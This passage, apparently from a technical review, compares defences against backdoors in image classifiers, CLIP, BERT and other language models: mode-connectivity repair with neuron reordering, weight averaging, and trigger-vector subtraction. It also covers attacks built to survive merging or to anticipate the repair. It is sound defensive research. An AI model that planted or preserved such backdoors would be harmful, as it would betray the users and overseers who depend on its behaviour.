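| ImageNet-100, durable Blended | 72.7 / 99.2 | 83.9 / 92.7 | 76.8 / 39.3 | 77.2 / 8.9 |

Peng and colleagues reduced attack success to below 15% in all their classifier tests, which also covered traffic signs. They used the same settings for every attack, as a real defender would have to. A single ordinary curve had left attack success at 99% for the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10.

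On CIFAR-10, though, SAU gave slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower attack success than symmetry connectivity on all four backdoors in the table. But symmetry connectivity is more dependable. SAU sometimes ruined the network's accuracy, which fell from 98% to 10% for a BadNets model on traffic signs, and it lost more accuracy than symmetry connectivity on ImageNet-100.

The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues also repaired models that had never had a backdoor, and accuracy fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet-100. For the Blended models in the table, it fell by 3.5 and 9.0 points. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that the difference can't be attributed to removing the backdoor, because a poisoned model also starts from a different accuracy than its clean counterpart, and the two effects can't be separated.

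They also explain why some repairs seem to improve a model. BackdoorBench, a widely used set of attacks and defences, never lowers the learning rate when it trains backdoored models for three attacks, including WaNet and Input-aware. These models start with unusually low accuracy, so almost any further training helps them. Changing that setting alone turned an average gain of 1.8 points on never-poisoned models into a loss of 0.8. Peng and colleagues built their experiments on BackdoorBench, which probably explains why their repair raised a WaNet model's accuracy from 90.6% to 92.0%.

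### Encoders without labels

Symmetry connectivity uses the model's original training objective, so it also works on image encoders trained without labels. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from about 99% to 4% on STL10 (a set of everyday photographs), 2% on traffic signs and 10% on house numbers. Accuracy on STL10 fell from 77% to 71%. SAU, applied to the encoder together with a classifier, left only 22% accuracy on the same task.

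On CLIP, attack success fell below 6% in every test, but some abilities got much worse. CLIP can classify images given only the class names, and its accuracy at this on CIFAR-10 fell from 70% to 42%. On VOC 2007, another photograph collection, accuracy rose. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the repair data, captioned photographs from MS-COCO, look more like VOC 2007 than like CIFAR-10.

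All the networks they repaired were convolutional. Kiss and colleagues credit *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* with first showing that aligned transformers can have linear mode connectivity. That paper describes several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its function, and reordering neurons is only one of them. A version of the repair for language models would therefore have more ways to misalign a copy, but it would also need a more complicated method to realign it.

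### An attacker who expects the repair

Peng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the method. The attacker reorders a copy of the backdoored model, joins the two models with a curve, and trains both ends and the curve on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. This training is meant to make the backdoor work all along the defender's first curve. The attacker then releases the model at one end.

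The repair still worked, reducing attack success to at most 7.3% across eight backdoors on CIFAR-10 and at most 9.6% on ImageNet-100. In plots for one of these models, backdoor loss rose much higher along the defender's curve than along the attacker's. Peng and colleagues say this is because the defender trains only on clean images and because many different reorderings can misalign the neurons about equally well, so the defender may not pick the one the attacker used.

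*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had almost never tested them against an attacker who knew the method. The attacker in this test did know it, but prepared for only one reordering and only for the first curve. An attacker who trained against many random reorderings, or against all three rounds, would be a harder test.

### What the theorem proves

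Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about curves from a model A to two other models, B and C. At every layer, C's activations on some dataset differ from A's by at least as much as B's do. The theorem also assumes that the weights of B and C are the same size in each layer, and that the two curves bend by equal amounts. It then gives upper bounds on the average loss along the curves, with

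upper bound for A to B ≤ upper bound for A to C.

Misaligning the neurons makes activations differ more, so it raises the upper bound on backdoor loss along the curve.

A higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss. If the bounds are 3 and 8, the loss could still be 0.05 along both curves, and the backdoor would work everywhere on both. The assumption about bends is also doubtful, because training sets each bend separately and a curve between misaligned networks probably has more to correct.

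The theorem also treats clean and triggered inputs alike, so misalignment raises the upper bound on clean loss too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and add the second curve because of it. To argue that backdoor loss stays high along that curve, they compare the second curve with one that ends at a hypothetical model with more of the backdoor left. This assumes that the first curve has already removed some of the backdoor. The selective effect on the backdoor has to come from training only on clean images, which the theorem doesn't analyse.

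### Reordering or extra training

The repaired models were trained for much longer than most of the models they were compared with. Three rounds of two 200-epoch curves take 1,200 epochs, compared with 100 for FT-SAM, up to 100 for SAU and 200 for a single ordinary curve. On CIFAR-10, 1,200 epochs on 2,500 images equal 60 passes through the full training set, which is more than half of the original training. Comparisons often omit this difference. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences almost never report how much computation the defences require.

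The appendices to Peng and colleagues' paper report results for different numbers of rounds and different positions t, but not for fine-tuning for 1,200 epochs or for six curves without the reordering. The main results therefore can't show how much the reordering contributes.

Two other results suggest that it does contribute. The first curve of the first round used the same images, learning rate and number of epochs as the single ordinary curve, so the main difference was the reordered endpoint. Attack success fell faster towards the middle of the reordered curve, as the toy model predicts. But clean accuracy also fell faster, so this comparison shows that reordering disrupts the network but not that it targets the backdoor.

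The CLIP repair is stronger evidence because it used very little training. The detailed settings give two epochs per curve, although the main text says 200. If two is right, the two rounds took eight epochs in batches of 32,768 examples, or roughly 30 to 150 updates. Attack success on STL10 still fell from 99% to below 1%, while a single ordinary curve with the same settings left it above 99%. The successful repair had four times as much clean training, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

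Even if the method works because of the reordering, the new basin may not be the reason, since A′ is in another basin and has exactly the same backdoor as A. Using the reordered copy may instead work by damaging every feature in the network at once. Training on clean images would then rebuild the ordinary features and leave the backdoor damaged. If so, adding random noise that lowers clean accuracy by the same amount, and then using the second curve, should work about as well. Peng and colleagues did not try this.

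The method's third step moves the network back towards A's clean-loss basin, and the second curve starts from A itself, so the repaired model may not end in another basin either. If it does end in A's basin, then that basin contains a model without a working backdoor, even though staying there was supposed to preserve the backdoor. Measuring the loss along the straight line between the two models would show whether they share a basin, but Peng and colleagues did not do this.

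Ending so close to A could make the backdoor easy to restore. In the four-weight chain, each weight still has 59% of its original value after three rounds, and raising each to 80% would make the backdoor work again. Min and colleagues used retuning to show that this kind of remnant can persist even when attack success is low. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, most repair methods did not prevent the backdoor from returning. Peng and colleagues did not retune their repaired models, so their results show that the backdoors stopped working but not whether they could return.

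## Whether straight lines in weight space lead out of the backdoor

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint often have no clean-loss barrier on the straight line between them, so a defender may not need a curve. Two repair methods move the suspect model along a straight line. Averaging combines its weights with those of other models from the same checkpoint. Subtraction estimates which direction in weight space strengthens the backdoor and moves the model the opposite way.

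### Averaging with related models

Suppose the pre-trained model has weights θ₀ and fine-tuning changes them by Δᵢ in the i-th model. The average of n fine-tuned models is

θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n.

Averaging n models shrinks a change that only one of them contains to 1/n of its size, while a change that all of them share keeps its full size. Models trained for the same task share much of what they learned, but perhaps only one has a given backdoor. In the toy classifier, the backdoor fails below 40% of its original strength. Averaging with one clean model would therefore leave it working, while averaging with two would disable it.

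Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, first proposed averaging model weights to remove backdoors. They fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews and planted five different backdoors by poisoning 20% of the training data. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Trigger | Before repair | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model alone |
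|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column is the practical minimum, because even a clean model misjudges some of the altered reviews. Averaging six models brought attack success within 11 points of that minimum for every trigger and kept clean accuracy at 93%. Averaging five models with different backdoors removed each backdoor more effectively than averaging the affected model with a single clean one. The same method reduced the rare-word backdoor's attack success to 7% in Llama-2-7B and 5% in Mistral-7B.

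The other models can be trained on different data, but then it matters more how many there are. Averaging the rare-word model with one clean model trained on IMDB reviews left attack success at 99.5%. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews reduced it to 13% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

Longer backdoor training also weakened the repair. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, attack success was still 67%, presumably because the longer training had produced a larger Δ. The method requires models with the same architecture and task, which a defender may not be able to find.

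### Backdoors that survive averaging

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones fine-tuned on the same dataset. After averaging, an ordinary patch backdoor succeeded only 0.2% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on ImageNet-100. BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, still succeeded 27% and 84% of the time on the same benchmarks. A stronger version that combined several attacks reached 97% and nearly 100%.

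BadMerging survives partly because the attacker optimises its trigger against the public pre-trained model, θ₀, and so exploits a weakness that every model fine-tuned from it inherits. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers worked even in mixtures of entirely clean models, where fixed patterns had no effect. Averaging leaves θ₀ intact, so it can't remove the weakness.

The inherited weakness is only part of the explanation. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) merged six CLIP models trained for different tasks, one of which had a BadMerging backdoor. A trigger aimed at car photographs already worked 79% of the time in the clean car model, and 98% after merging. But in another set of six, a trigger aimed at CIFAR-10 worked 11% of the time in the clean CIFAR-10 model, which is about chance, and 100% after merging.

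Averaging should also fail when several of the models carry the same backdoor, since the average keeps k/n of the backdoor's weight change if k of the n models carry it. Pawlak and colleagues tested a version of this by adding the weight changes from two backdoors to one model. The second backdoor made the first more effective, especially when the two differed only in random seed or trigger position. The effect was weaker across different target classes and tasks. A defender could therefore preserve the backdoor by averaging models that different people trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

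*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language-model backdoor aimed at merged models had an attack success rate of 92% when two models were averaged and 0% when seven were.

### Subtracting a trigger vector

Averaging weakens a backdoor without locating it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, first find the direction that strengthens it. They take the backdoored weights θ_b and briefly fine-tune them on triggered images with the planted label, which gives weights θ_b+t. The repair is then

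τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

repaired weights = θ_b − ατ,

where τ is the trigger vector and α sets how far to move. They choose α by trying a range of values on validation data.

The first experiments used CLIP image classifiers on three datasets, with 3% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were a square of random noise, faint noise over the whole image, and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). With 2,000 triggered examples, subtraction reduced attack success from at least 91% to at most 2% in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger. The models kept between 95% and 99% of their clean accuracy.

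A trigger vector computed from an ImageNet model also worked on models backdoored with the same trigger on other datasets. It reduced attack success to 0.5% or less on CIFAR-100, where the planted label was the same as on ImageNet. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the planted label was different, but attack success still fell to between 1% and 5%. Clean accuracy on SUN397 fell by about one point for the warping trigger and by 12 points for the faint-noise trigger. The vector therefore captures something about the trigger beyond its link to one label.

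The team then backdoored complete CLIP models by training them on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of which were poisoned. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, both in percent, for the larger of two models. Clean fine-tuning used 100,000 captioned images, and subtraction with the known trigger used 1,500 captioned images containing that trigger. BadCLIP is a patch optimised to resist clean fine-tuning.

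| Backdoor | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Subtraction, known trigger | Subtraction, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise square | 74.9 / 99.9 | 69.7 / 58.0 | 74.2 / 0.1 | 74.3 / 15.3 |
| Faint noise | 74.8 / 99.9 | 69.3 / 14.3 | 74.3 / 0.2 | 73.7 / 1.2 |
| Warping | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.7 / 37.7 | 74.1 / 0.2 | 74.4 / 0.0 |
| BadCLIP | 74.8 / 100 | 71.2 / 93.3 | 72.7 / 0.1 | no result |

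Knowing the trigger gives subtraction a large advantage, so the table doesn't compare the methods fairly. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the same triggered examples, is a fairer comparison. It matched subtraction for one or two epochs, but clean accuracy then often dropped sharply. Subtraction is more stable because it moves the weights only along one fixed line.

Subtraction also removed the BadMerging backdoor from merged models. In one, attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.05%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Subtraction can move the weights past all of the models, while averaging can only shrink the differences between them. This may be why subtraction works even when the trigger exploits a weakness in the shared parent.

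### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

For the last column of the table, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed each trigger with DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images similar internal features. They stamped this pattern on clean images, assumed that the planted label was the class the backdoored model then predicted, and computed the trigger vector as before. They kept increasing α for about ten steps after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, because attack success with the real trigger was still falling. They ended the search when the loss of clean accuracy reached a set limit.

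The repair depends on how well the trigger is reconstructed. DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP, so there was nothing to subtract. For a backdoor triggered by a wave pattern, the reconstructed pattern made both the backdoored model and a clean model answer "television". The team found the real planted label, "banana", by comparing the two models' scores, which a defender without a clean copy of the model could not have done. In the smaller CLIP model, subtraction then reduced this backdoor's success rate from 99% to 5%, and clean accuracy fell from 61% to 55%.

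Pawlak and colleagues tried to avoid reconstruction by subtracting the vector of a generic trigger, a white square. They expected this to help because different backdoors change the weights in partly similar ways. In the ten-model averages, the subtraction reduced BadMerging's success only from 27% to 21% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 67% on ImageNet-100. In the six-task merge, it reduced attack success from 98% to 64%, and average clean accuracy fell from 64% to 43%.

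Zhu and colleagues got much better results on the same merge by training a second model and moving the merged model's weights halfway along the straight line to it. They learned perturbations that activate suspicious features in the merged model, then trained the second model to classify perturbed images correctly. Attack success fell to 0.5% and clean accuracy fell to 59%. When two of the six merged models had backdoors, aimed at different tasks, the repair reduced attack success from 89% to 0.7% on one task and from 94% to 10%, about chance for ten classes, on the other.

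### Direction or wall

These repairs test the strong form of the geometric argument's second premise, that every model in the clean-loss basin keeps the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues followed a straight line from a clean CLIP model to a backdoored one. Clean accuracy stayed level along the line, while attack success rose sharply. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern for clean fine-tuning of ResNets.

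The larger CLIP model provides stronger evidence. With the trigger known, subtraction removed three of its backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Clean fine-tuning lowered it by four to six points, and those backdoors still worked 14% to 58% of the time. The clean run took about 15,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the trigger vector came from about 120 steps at a tenth of that rate, so unless α was very large, clean fine-tuning could have moved the weights much further than subtraction did. A nearby model without the backdoor existed, but training on clean data didn't lead to it.

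I think this refutes the strong form of the premise for these CLIP models and triggers. The conclusion depends on accuracy, though, because neither team reported clean loss along the line, so a small loss barrier could have gone unnoticed. The evidence is also weaker where the repair reduced clean accuracy more. In a convolutional CLIP model fine-tuned on SUN397, subtracting the noise-square vector left attack success at 5% but reduced clean accuracy from 77% to 67%, so the repaired model had probably left the region of low clean loss.

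The averaged BERT models support the same conclusion, since their clean accuracy on film reviews hardly changed. The six-task merges provide little evidence about basins because their average clean accuracy was already about 20 points below that of the separate models, so the merged model was not at low loss on every task.

These results don't affect the weaker premise that the models fine-tuning actually reaches keep the backdoor. A defender finds a path out of the backdoor by using triggered examples or other people's models, and clean fine-tuning has neither. The gradient explanation predicts this, but the results don't rule out the width explanation. Subtraction moves the weights in a direction chosen to raise backdoor loss, so a large enough α would take them out of even a wide basin.

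Abdelraheem and colleagues also claim that clean and triggered behaviour occupy separate directions in CLIP's weights. They split the total change from fine-tuning into the scaled trigger vector and a remainder, then added different amounts of each to the pre-trained model. Over a large range, the trigger part hardly affected predictions on clean images, and the remainder hardly affected predictions on triggered ones. This partly follows from how they made the split, because they got the remainder by subtracting a trigger vector already known to leave clean accuracy nearly intact. A more informative result is that the trigger part had much the same effect on triggered images with or without the remainder.

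This separation may depend on the kind of model. Zhu and colleagues give a bound on how far an output of a mixed network can differ from the same mixture of the two networks' outputs:

difference ≤ ½α(1 − α)λD²,

where α is here the share of the second model, D is the distance between the two models, and λ limits the curvature of the output along the line. Straight-line repairs should therefore work best when fine-tuning has moved the models only a short way through a smooth region. Pawlak and colleagues likewise attribute the linear behaviour they rely on to large models and extensive pre-training, and leave its extension to language models open.

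The separation appears to be less clean in language models. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, repaired models with known triggers much as Fu and Gao repaired adapters, by deleting the direction in which the trigger shifts a layer's activations. A single direction captured most of the backdoor, but it overlapped substantially with the directions behind the model's refusals of harmful requests, and removing it alone made a Qwen3-4B model more likely to comply with them. Kim and colleagues therefore held four refusal directions fixed during the edit. The constrained edit reduced attack success to 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code and barely changed the models' safety.
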